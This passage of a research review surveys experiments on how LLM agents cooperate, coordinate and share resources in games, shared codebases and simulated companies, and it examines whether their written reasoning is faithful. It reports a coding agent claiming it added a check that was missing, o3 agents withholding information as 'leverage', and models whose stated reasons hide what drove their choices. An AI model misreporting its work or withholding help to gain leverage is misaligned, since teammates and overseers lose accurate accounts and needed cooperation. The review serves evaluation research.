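In one of Khatua and colleagues' examples, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. This looks like a broken promise, though a merge can drop code that an agent did write without warning. Mediratta and colleagues describe pairs of agents that agreed on a correct design and still failed, in some cases because each agent left the merging to the other.

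*AECP* (2026), which proposes a communication protocol for coding agents, notes that when agents broke promises or ignored messages, they had communicated but their later actions didn't fit what they had communicated. Together these account for 37 of the 50 failures, so sending more messages would probably not help much.

### Coordinating without talking

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents work with partners they have never met or trained with. Its games involve no messages or promises, so failures depend mainly on how well each agent reasons about the other.

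In their simplest game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog on her side of a wall. She can turn on a light on Bob's side or leave it off without losing points. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which loses the pair 5 points, or end the game, which gains them 1 point. If the game continues, Bob can guess the animal or decline to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he guesses right, loses 10 if he guesses wrong, and gains half a point if he declines.

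If Alice and Bob both take "light on" to mean "cat", they can earn 10 points every time. But "light on" could just as well mean "dog", and they have no way to agree in advance. Removing the wall earns a certain 5. If p is the probability that Bob reads the light as Alice intends, and he always guesses, signalling earns on average

$$10p - 10(1 - p) = 20p - 10$$

This exceeds 5 only if p is above 0.75. With a stranger, p is about one half, so Alice should remove the wall.

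Many strong models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", then chose "light on" for "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural reading of "light on" was "dog". When playing against copies of themselves, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75.

Some models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from the light. Each run starts afresh with one animal in view. These models probably looked for a way to signal that animal without considering what they would have done if they had seen the other one.

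Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy didn't help. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time with this information, compared with about 75% in the standard game. It could reasonably rely on a copy to share its habits, but it then turned the light on for both animals.

More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 points at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, because it more often relied on an assumed convention that its partner didn't share. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time at high effort, while the much smaller Qwen3-14B removed it over 95% of the time.

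Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. With this instruction, four models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.5, scored exactly 5 in every pairing, so they could evidently carry out the safe plan once they were alerted to the problem.

The instruction backfired in a ten-round version, where agents can establish a convention by trial and error. With the instruction, GPT-5.2 kept choosing the safe option and averaged 50 points out of 100, compared with 83 without it. So GPT-5.2 coordinates well when it gets feedback from its partner, but has trouble in the single round because it acts as if the agents had already agreed.

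#### Newer agents that test their plans

A team that included some of the same researchers got much better results by letting models write and test programs. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each model up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game, test it with copies of itself and revise it. The finished program then played with programs from separate runs. In one version of the card game Yokai, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 7.1 with copies of themselves and 6.9 with programs from other runs. Human pairs scored 5.7.

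Weaker models did worse, so capability helped, but the chance to test a plan probably mattered too. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both studies. It usually gambled on the light in the cat-and-dog game, but in six versions of a cooking game its programs coordinated with unfamiliar partners better than specialised earlier methods did.

Chirra and colleagues also varied the goal they gave the models. Stronger models coordinated better with whichever partners the goal specified, copies or unfamiliar ones. But when the goal was the highest score with copies, the stronger models' programs lost more points with unfamiliar partners.

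### Able to share, but not always willing

o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both the maze study and the experiment in which Yadav and colleagues separated competence from cooperation. In the mazes, pairs of o3 scored 0.88 and pairs of Sonnet 4 scored 0.48. In the company, the order was reversed, with o3 at 17% of the ceiling and Sonnet 4 at 65%. A single general skill at teamwork can't explain both results.

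o3 can clearly explain what it knows to a partner, and in the maze example it did so before anyone asked. That makes a general inability to share information an unlikely reason for its poor results in the company. Its separate revenue there may have made the difference, but so may the workload, since it had nine teammates instead of one. GPT-4.1-mini did badly in both experiments, which fits a lack of skill.

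o3's success in the mazes doesn't show that it is generous, because a selfish agent would also want to reach the goal. The same applies to the cat-and-dog game, where Alice and Bob receive one joint score.

The coding tasks are less clear-cut because each agent has its own feature to deliver and could protect it while neglecting its partner's. In Mediratta and colleagues' contradictory tasks, 58% of the failures by agents working in parallel involved two pieces of code that each worked alone but not together. Those failures could occur because an agent didn't care about its partner's request or didn't understand it.

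## Comparisons across many models and many wordings

o3 explained itself well in the mazes but shared little in the company, so one task can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in another. Most of the experiments so far also compared only a few models. Larger studies have put many models through the same games, or the same game through many wordings.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

Affonso ran the broadest comparison, in which 25 models from seven developers played 38 games and made 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds against the same opponent. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and everything that had happened so far, and labeled the options with neutral letters in random order.

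The models scored similarly in coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, with a standard deviation of 6% of the mean. Cooperation rates varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. On average, the models cooperated 39% of the time, close to the human rate of 37% in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

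These rates are averages over ten games, although Affonso sometimes presents them as results for the prisoner's dilemma. Four of the games are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three are public goods games, and the other three involve a shared resource, a restaurant bill and a crowded bar.

Some of these games are awkward measures of cooperation. In the harshest prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 points each, while a lone defector gets 7 and its partner gets nothing. Two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 points each, so constant cooperation isn't the best the pair can do. In the bar game, going out is worthwhile only if fewer than 60% of players go, and it isn't obvious which choice counts as cooperative.

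The three public goods games have four players, who can each contribute up to ten tokens, and the marginal returns are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. Affonso reports no separate rates for these games, so the study doesn't show how much any model contributed, or whether models contributed more when the marginal return was higher.

### Developer, size or opponents

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, reasoning ability or generation does. Anthropic's four larger models all cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano cooperated 6.3% and 1.5% of the time.

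The evidence for this ranking of predictors is thin, because it consists only of each developer's average and range. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models in the published rates, but sorting the 25 models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

Splitting the models by price explains their cooperation almost as well as grouping them by developer. The nine most expensive models cooperated 55% of the time on average, and the 16 cheaper ones 30%. This split accounts for 36% of the variance with only two groups, whereas a random split would account for about 4%. If price is a rough guide to size, size looks at least as important as developer.

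But the two sets of models also faced different opponents. The expensive models played only scripted strategies, such as tit-for-tat, while the cheaper ones also played one another. Many models mostly do what their opponent did in the previous round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected. The expensive models' opponents had cooperated in 66% of the preceding rounds, compared with 44% for the cheaper models' opponents.

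Anthropic's smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, cooperated 39.8% of the time, about 30 points less than the larger Claude models. Affonso sees this gap as a sign that cooperation grows with capability. But Haiku's opponents had cooperated in only half of the preceding rounds, compared with 72% for Opus 4.6's opponents. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did and responded in its usual way, its cooperation rate after the first round would have been about 51% instead of 37%, still below Opus's 68%.

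Nearly half of the gap could therefore come from differences in how the opponents played. The models caused some of those differences, though, because tit-for-tat defects only against a player that defected in the previous round.

OpenAI's small models can be compared more directly because they all played the same opponents. In this family, the larger GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated more often than GPT-4.1 Nano, 38.5% of the time compared with 15.1%.

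Turning on thinking barely changed how often the models cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% of the time with thinking and 39.8% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with thinking and 28.5% without it. Even with thinking off, the models usually wrote some explanation of their choice, which may have narrowed the difference.

### Opposite trends at OpenAI and Google

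Affonso also found that newer OpenAI models cooperated less than older ones, while newer Google models cooperated more. The table sorts the models by size because the published OpenAI trend is based on comparing an older mini model with a newer nano model.

| Model line | Cooperation rate, oldest to newest |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, full size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
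| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

The small OpenAI models became much less cooperative, while cooperation among the full-size ones fell and then largely recovered. Cooperation rose steadily among Google's Flash models, but the company's newest Pro model cooperated less than the one before it. So the trends hold only for each company's cheaper models.

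Affonso warns that a company replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would get a model that defects 33 times as often. The published rates imply that it would defect less than twice as often, since GPT-4o Mini already defected about half the time. That is still a large change for a company that expected the new model to behave like the old one.

### Three patterns in the last round

The models know which round is the last. According to Affonso, people who also know this cooperate in the last round 10 to 20% of the time.

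| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 played the last round like any other. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games until the ninth round and then always defected. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated.

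Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not reason backwards from the end of the game. Their choices also fit the simpler rule of copying the opponent's last move. Opus rarely cooperated after a defection, and a model that valued cooperation for its own sake would presumably have done so more often.

Gemini 3 Pro plays as we would expect a selfish player with some foresight to play, cooperating only while its partner can still respond. Its overall cooperation rate of 56.2% is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a partner it will never meet again.

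### Why the same models defect in one-shot games

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash defected almost every time in CoopEval's one-shot games, but they cooperated 69.0% and 56.8% of the time, respectively, in Affonso's games.

For Gemini, repetition is probably enough to explain the difference. The last round of a repeated game is effectively a one-shot game, and the Gemini 3 models defected in that round too.

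Repetition can't explain all of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, because it still cooperated in about a third of last rounds. The instructions may account for the rest. CoopEval told the models to maximise their own points, while Affonso's prompt gives the rules and history, then asks for a choice without setting a goal. Nobody has changed these features one at a time for Sonnet 4.5, so it's unclear how much each contributes.

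### Keeping a shared resource alive

An older experiment gave a more hopeful picture of capability. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses if it drops below five tons.

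Together, the five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without shrinking a full lake. Restraint can benefit even a selfish agent here, unlike contributing in a one-shot public goods game. If the other four take 10 tons each, the fifth can empty the lake and get 60 tons at once, or take 10 tons a month and get 120 over the year.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, across the lake and two similar scenarios about a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o sustained the resource for the full year in eight runs (53.3%), Claude 3 Opus in seven, GPT-4 Turbo in six, Qwen-110B in three and GPT-4 in one. The other models never sustained it for the full year, and most of them exhausted it in the first month.

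Stronger models did better, but the differences among the top three amount to one run each. Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the models' inability to foresee the long-term effects of taking too much. Discussion reduced overuse by 21%, and a moral prompt, covered later, also helped. When a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that survived fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

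#### Later results with shared resources

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse" (2025)* added newer models. DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4o-mini lasted only one month under the standard instructions.

GPT-4o-mini did much better in a related game from *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026). Groups of four GPT-4o-mini agents kept a pool of $120 going for all 12 rounds in every run, as did groups of GPT-4o, GPT-5, o3 and Llama-3.3-70B agents. Groups of o4-mini agents did so in only 40% of runs.

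In this version, an agent that takes $3 earns one point, while leaving the $3 in the pool earns each of the four agents 0.75 points. An agent that leaves the money therefore gives up only a quarter of a point, and the group's total rises by two points.

The high survival rates also don't show how much the groups earned. A group would earn the most, 1,440 points, if nobody took anything. GPT-5 and o3 took as much as the pool could sustain and earned about 925 points, while GPT-4o took less and earned 1,052.

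When Borah let one agent take everything the others had left, GPT-4o's groups still survived every run, but GPT-5's never did.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reuses Piatti and colleagues' lake with newer models. Each of five agents needs seven units of fish a round and starves without them. A full lake can supply 50 units a round, well above the 35 they need together. The table gives the results when agents could talk but could not make binding rules.

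| Model | Runs with no collapse and no starvation | Rounds with overfishing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 of 5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 of 5 | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 5 | 21% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3 of 5 | 5% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 3 of 5 | 7% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 of 5 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 5 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The two lowest-scoring models failed in opposite ways, so a low score in this game doesn't always mean greed. Haiku's agents overfished in every round and emptied the lake within about three. Mistral Large's agents never overfished, and the lake lasted all 12 rounds, but on average more than three of the five agents starved.

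Reasoning helped in a harsher version, where the lake couldn't feed everyone and agents could vote on laws. Extended thinking raised the share of runs that reached the end without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful runs succeeded by removing members from the group, which Rehm doesn't count as starvation, so it would be odd to call the result more cooperative.

Some failures come from poor coordination. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested GovSim without communication, a setting in which identical agents tend to make identical choices. The total gain was 207 when each agent tried to predict the others and respond, and 400 when the agents instead used their publicly known roles to work out who should do what. This changed how the agents reasoned without giving them a new reason to be generous.

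#### Results for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang et al., 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Teams of five identical agents moved around a map collecting apples and could not talk to each other. They played five trials of up to 400 steps on each map and had to discover some of its rules.

In one game, apples grow only if someone cleans a shared river. Cleaning earns nothing directly, so it is a public good. In the other, apples grow back faster when the agents leave more on nearby trees.

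Claude Opus 5.5 did best in both games. In the orchard, only Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol clearly outperformed a simple program that ate every apple as soon as it could. Every team eventually stripped the orchard bare. Apples left at the end of a trial are worth nothing, so running out isn't necessarily a mistake, and when it happens matters more than whether it does.

In the river game, fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river. When Guo and colleagues mixed five different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean enough, though this lowered its own score. A single agent could not save the orchard, because it could not replace what the others ate. The same model might therefore look effective in a game about contributing but ineffective in one about restraint.

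The hidden rules make it hard to tell whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. In the river game, agents had to find out which of 16 ordered pairs of tools removed which kind of waste, and each model saw only three maps. These results can't show what Opus 5.5 would do in an ordinary public goods game with the rules written out.

### The same game in 40 wordings

A cooperation rate is more useful if it stays the same when someone describes the game differently. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, tested this with seven one-shot tasks and 40 alternative wordings of each. In the public goods task, four people might pay into a fund for laboratory equipment or a training budget. The endowment and multiplier vary from trial to trial, but the rules for calculating payoffs don't change.

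The researchers tested GPT-4.1 Nano, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. For each model, they used data from some of the wordings to fit a simple formula that predicts the model's choices from the payoffs alone. They fitted a second formula to data from a new wording, then used both formulas to predict further choices in that wording. If the wording doesn't matter, the predictions should be similar.

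To compare them, Dong and colleagues sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins and calculated the total variation distance:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b) - Q(a,b)\right|$$

P(a, b) is the share of cases in which the model chose a and the first formula's prediction fell in bin b, and Q(a, b) is the same share for the second formula. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

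| Task | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choice between two lotteries | 0.052 |
| Guessing a fraction of the average guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-player game with a payoff table | about 0.20 |
| Public goods game | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum game | 0.480 |
| Dictator game | 0.525 |
| Trust game | 0.525 |

The average over all seven was 0.349. Dong and colleagues conclude that behaviour carries over poorly between wordings, especially in tasks involving fairness or cooperation.

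The ranking of tasks may partly reflect how many answers each one allows. In the lottery task, the model can only answer A or B, so disagreements between the two formulas can cancel out. In the public goods game, it can give any whole number of dollars up to a limit that can be as high as $2,000. Many answers will occur only once in the data, so every disagreement about them adds to the distance. The four tasks with the largest distances are the four in which the model names a sum of money.

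Other measures in the same study suggest a smaller effect. Formulas fitted to other wordings had prediction errors only about 3% larger than those of formulas fitted to the new wording. Knowing the wording explained a further 7.6 percentage points of the variation in choices. With step-by-step reasoning, these figures fell to about 1% and 3.4 points. All these figures are averages over all seven tasks, so the effect on public goods contributions alone could be larger.

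Asking for step-by-step reasoning also reduced the average distance, from 0.373 to 0.326. The distance fell by 13.5% in the public goods game but rose by 21.3% in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1 was among the steadiest models in three tasks, but Dong and colleagues did not run it in the public goods game, so we don't know whether a reasoning model's contributions depend less on the wording.

A different story can also give a model a sensible reason to act differently. Many people would give more to a fund shared with coworkers than to one shared with strangers, even if the payoffs were the same. Dong and colleagues count any such change as a failure, because they assume only the payoffs should matter.

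Telling a model what to value can have a much larger effect than changing the story. In a separate test by Rehm, agents voted on a law that would remove them from a group facing starvation. They voted for it 91% of the time when given a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when given one about self-interest.

### The same model in different games

Changing the game can also make a model that seemed cooperative look uncooperative, or the reverse. Several models appear in more than one of the experiments in this report, sometimes with very different results.

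| Model | Less cooperative result | More cooperative result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% across Affonso's ten games | 100% in Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9% across Affonso's ten games | 93.5% of its endowment in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game with sanctions |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% in Li and Shirado's one-shot public goods game | 71.5% of its endowment in the game with sanctions |
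| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost never in CoopEval's one-shot games | 69.0% across Affonso's ten games |

These percentages don't all measure the same thing, and the opponents differ. But the gaps are too large for small differences in scoring to explain.

Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely cooperated in Affonso's study, which randomised the order of the options. This strengthens the suspicion that its cooperation in Li and Shirado's games was partly a preference for the first option. The two studies also differ in their payoffs and number of rounds, so option order may not fully explain the gap.

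Llama-3.3-70B is harder to explain. Against Affonso's mix of opponents, it cooperated 14.3% of the time after the other player cooperated and 22.2% after a defection. A player that cooperates more after a defection would be easy to exploit. But in the game with sanctions, Llama played only copies of itself, which started by giving and may never have tried to exploit it.

### How old the tested models are

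Many of these results come from models that are no longer close to the state of the art. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (August 2026) uses GovSim to test GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, both released in April 2025, and Llama-3.3-70B, released in December 2024. Dong and colleagues' June study includes Llama 3.1, which was then almost two years old.

| Kind of test | Newest models with results |
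|---|---|
| Public goods game with sanctions | o3-mini |
| Free helping with separate revenue | Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini |
| One-shot public goods game | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash |
| One-shot prisoner's dilemma | GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Repeated social dilemmas | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Coordination with a shared score | Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
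| Shared resources on a map | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna |

The two rows that matter most here cover the oldest models. The main evidence that reasoning models free-ride when others can punish them comes from early 2025, and the evidence that some capable models withhold free help comes from models released later that year. Neither experiment seems to have published results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6. OpenAI's and Google's models changed so much from one generation to the next that the older results are a weak guide to how these newer models would behave.

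## What the models write and compute before they choose

Because the same model can look generous in one game and selfish in another, researchers have also studied what happens before it chooses. Most read the explanations models write. A few have examined or changed the activity inside a model, which is harder but gives better evidence about causes.

### The reasons models give for contributing

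In the game with sanctions, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents explain every decision. They used GPT-4o to sort the explanations into 15 categories, such as "cooperative argument" and "risk aversion". An explanation could fall into several categories.

The table shows the results for decisions about how much to contribute. "Economic reasoning" covers maximising payoffs, playing an equilibrium strategy, free-riding and being content with the current payoff.

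| Contributions over the game | Models | Cooperative argument | Economic reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose | The four ordinary models | 91.5% | 86.4% |
| Fell | o1-mini | 28.1% | 92.0% |
| Barely changed | o3-mini, low and medium effort | 72.1% | 40.6% |
| Swung up and down | o1-preview; o3-mini, high effort | 40.0% | 79.0% |

The large gap between 91.5% and 28.1% is limited evidence about causes, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sorted the agents by what they did and then compared their explanations. An agent that gives all 20 tokens will usually mention cooperation, and one that gives nothing can hardly do so. The same gap would appear if agents chose for some other reason and then wrote an explanation to fit the choice. A more informative test would check whether an agent's explanation in one round predicts a change in its contribution in the next.

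The ordinary models used economic reasoning almost as often as o1-mini did. One Llama agent wrote that giving 20 tokens would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Each token returned only about 0.23 to the contributor, so the agent was wrong about its own payoff unless it was thinking of later rounds or of rewards from the others.

o3-mini is the awkward case for the view that reasoning models hold back because they calculate their own gain. At low and medium effort, it used economic reasoning less than half as often as the ordinary models and usually mentioned cooperation. It still contributed less than they did.

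o1-mini's explanations also depended on what it was deciding. They appealed to cooperation, norms or fairness in 33.1% of its contribution decisions but in 82.6% of its decisions about punishments and rewards. So o1-mini could produce cooperative arguments and often did, just not when deciding what to give.

Some of the paper's more detailed percentages can't be right. For o1-mini's contribution decisions, the paper reports 6.3% for risk management as a whole but 26.8% for fear of punishment, which is one part of risk management. The same 26.8% appears for two other groups. None of the doubtful figures has a confidence interval, though the figures in the table above do.

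GPT-4o classified the text in a field of each agent's answer. A reasoning model such as o1-mini reasons before it starts that answer, so the field may only summarize that reasoning or give a justification added afterwards.

The order of the fields matters for an ordinary model because its explanation can affect its contribution in the same round only if it writes the explanation first. The standard prompt asked for the explanation and then the number of tokens. The version that told a story about a community project asked for the contribution first, and Llama still gave nearly all its tokens. It evidently didn't need to write a cooperative argument before each contribution, although it could still read its explanations from earlier rounds.

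### Selfish reasons for cooperating

Tewolde and colleagues used the same method in CoopEval, with GPT-5.2 sorting the explanations into a new set of 15 categories. In the plain one-shot games, where recent models nearly always defected, almost no explanation mentioned trust or the good of the group. The few that did came from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned on.

The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation benefit the individual player, such as contracts and repeated play. Models cooperated far more often, but their most common reasons were their own payoff and equilibrium play. In the public goods game, about 90% of explanations mentioned self-interest. Models, mostly Gemini and Claude, occasionally cited reciprocity in repeated play.

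These models had instructions to maximise their own points, so their explanations partly repeat the prompt. Still, the results show that a model can cooperate without giving a cooperative reason. A high contribution is therefore weak evidence of concern for the group, even when the model understands the game perfectly.

The analysis leaves out Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off, because that version gave no explanations. The omission is unfortunate, since that version provides the main evidence that recent models defect without reasoning.

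### o3's private thoughts about bargaining

In the company where helping is free, each agent writes a private thought every round before it acts. Yadav and colleagues collected 8,807 of these thoughts and used software to search them for set phrases. They counted a thought as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding, used terms such as "leverage" or "bargaining chip", or put the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases like "wait for" because an agent that writes this may just be expecting a reply.

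The table compares these counts with how well each team did when software made all the requests and the agents only had to share.

| Model | Thoughts with hard defection | Market terms per 1,000 words | Share of ceiling with automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 | 15.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 | 70.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 | 30.1% |
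| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.7 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.9 | 99.1% |

o3's agents used terms such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in about 1,000 thoughts. One wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the company has no market and senders keep everything they send. This is the best evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose.

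Yadav and colleagues go further and conclude that the thoughts confirm deliberate choices by all the models they class as unwilling. That group includes o3-mini, whose thoughts almost never contain this language. o3-mini did about as badly as o3 when software made the requests, but its thoughts look like those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which shared freely. It is at least as plausible that o3-mini lost track of the many messages as that it refused to help.

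The o3-mini thoughts may also come from unusual runs, since the task total listed beside them, 27.2, is implausibly low. The paper also says the thoughts come from 45 runs, but eight models with five runs each would make 40. If o3-mini did perform that badly in these runs, the lack of bargaining language is even harder to explain as deliberate withholding.

A phrase search can miscount in both directions. "Leverage" is also a verb, as in "leverage the directory", and a search for "withhold" would catch an agent that wrote that it wouldn't withhold. Even real bargaining can lead to sharing, as when one GPT-5-mini agent proposed a "direct swap" that met both agents' needs. A Gemini 2.5 Pro agent answered requests first "to build goodwill". It also treated sharing as an investment, but the researchers' search patterns count that phrase as cooperative. The two models may differ more in their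 willingness to go first than in whether they expect something back.

Rereading old plans probably wasn't the main problem. Agents could read their own earlier thoughts, so a plan to bargain might have persisted because it stayed in the prompt. But o3 did little better in the version that left out both those thoughts and the revenue board.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written thoughts may rationalise a choice rather than determine it. They take the consistency across runs as a sign that the thoughts capture something real, but a model could rationalise its choices just as consistently.

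### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on. It recommends that researchers who use traces as evidence test their faithfulness and report the result. None of the three analyses above includes such a test.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers put a hint about the answer in the prompt. Models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Reasoning traces tend to be more faithful when a model needs the reasoning to do the task well. On other tasks they can be "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

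A one-shot prisoner's dilemma takes little reasoning, so a recent model may well decide to defect before it writes anything. Its trace would then be a poor guide to why it defected. Tracking dozens of requests in Yadav and colleagues' company takes more reasoning, so traces there may be more reliable. This is a guess, because *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. It also cites evidence that internal traces may be more faithful than the text a model shows, which is another reason to be cautious about explanations given in an answer.

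A reasoning trace can change a model's choice, and so lower cooperation, even if the reasons it gives don't accurately explain that choice. GPT-4o, for example, contributed less once it had to write out its steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that models don't acknowledge the influence of their own reasoning on their answers.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, describes a useful test. Researchers take the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning trace, change them in the prompt, and check whether the model's choice changes as the trace implies.

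Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' robustness checks come close to this by accident. A Llama agent wrote that a large contribution might influence how others punished and rewarded it, yet Llama gave just as much when punishment was a third as strong. An o1-mini agent said it gave nothing because its group had no way to enforce cooperation. If so, weaker punishment should have lowered o1-mini's contributions, but they rose slightly. Each comparison relies on single runs and one quotation, and the rewards stayed the same, so the checks are only weak evidence that the stated reasons weren't decisive.

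A similar test would be simple to run on o3. Software could answer all of an o3 agent's requests while its teammates still needed information from it. An agent that withheld information only to gain leverage would then have no reason to keep withholding it.

### Inferring a strategy from the choices alone

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, uses a model's choices, rather than its traces, to infer how deeply it reasons. In level-k theory, a level-0 player has no strategy, a level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player does the same against level-1 players, and so on.

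The standard example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. If level-0 players average 50, a level-k player guesses

$$50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

which is about 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3. In equilibrium everyone guesses 0. People average about 37.

Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Apart from the 3-billion and 32-billion models, larger models generally guessed lower numbers, which is consistent with deeper reasoning. The largest model guessed 44.4 whatever the temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. That number lies between levels 0 and 1, but it is also 100 × (2/3)², so the model may instead have taken two steps down from the highest possible number. We can't tell which from the guess alone.

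The models also played a ten-round public goods game with a marginal return of 0.4. Teo gave them a stated average for the other players' contributions and measured how much more they gave for each extra token in that average. The increase grew with model size, from 0.12–0.23 tokens in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.47–0.70 in the largest, which is close to the range for people who cooperate conditionally.

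This looks more like reciprocity, though Teo treats it as another measure of depth. A selfish level-1 player in this game would give nothing, no matter what the others gave. The largest model's behaviour is therefore further from selfish calculation than the small models' behaviour.

Over the ten rounds, the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, while people's fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it almost never cut its contribution in a final round, even with a reminder in the prompt that it was the last.

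Teo concludes that the models retrieve a stock response to a type of game and stick with it. This could explain why the label or framing of a game sometimes matters more than its details. Teo's conclusion can't be true of every model, since Gemini 3 Pro abruptly stopped cooperating in the last round of Affonso's games. Teo suggests that models larger than those tested may be able to reason backwards from the end of a game. The study describes only behaviour, as Teo acknowledges, so it doesn't establish whether the models really retrieve a response.

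In the same study, versions of Qwen trained to follow instructions made higher first contributions than the base versions, which had only learned to continue text. No other setting affected the first contribution as much. An ordinary model's generous early contributions may therefore come partly from its training as an assistant rather than from reasoning about the game.

### Promises and the activity behind them

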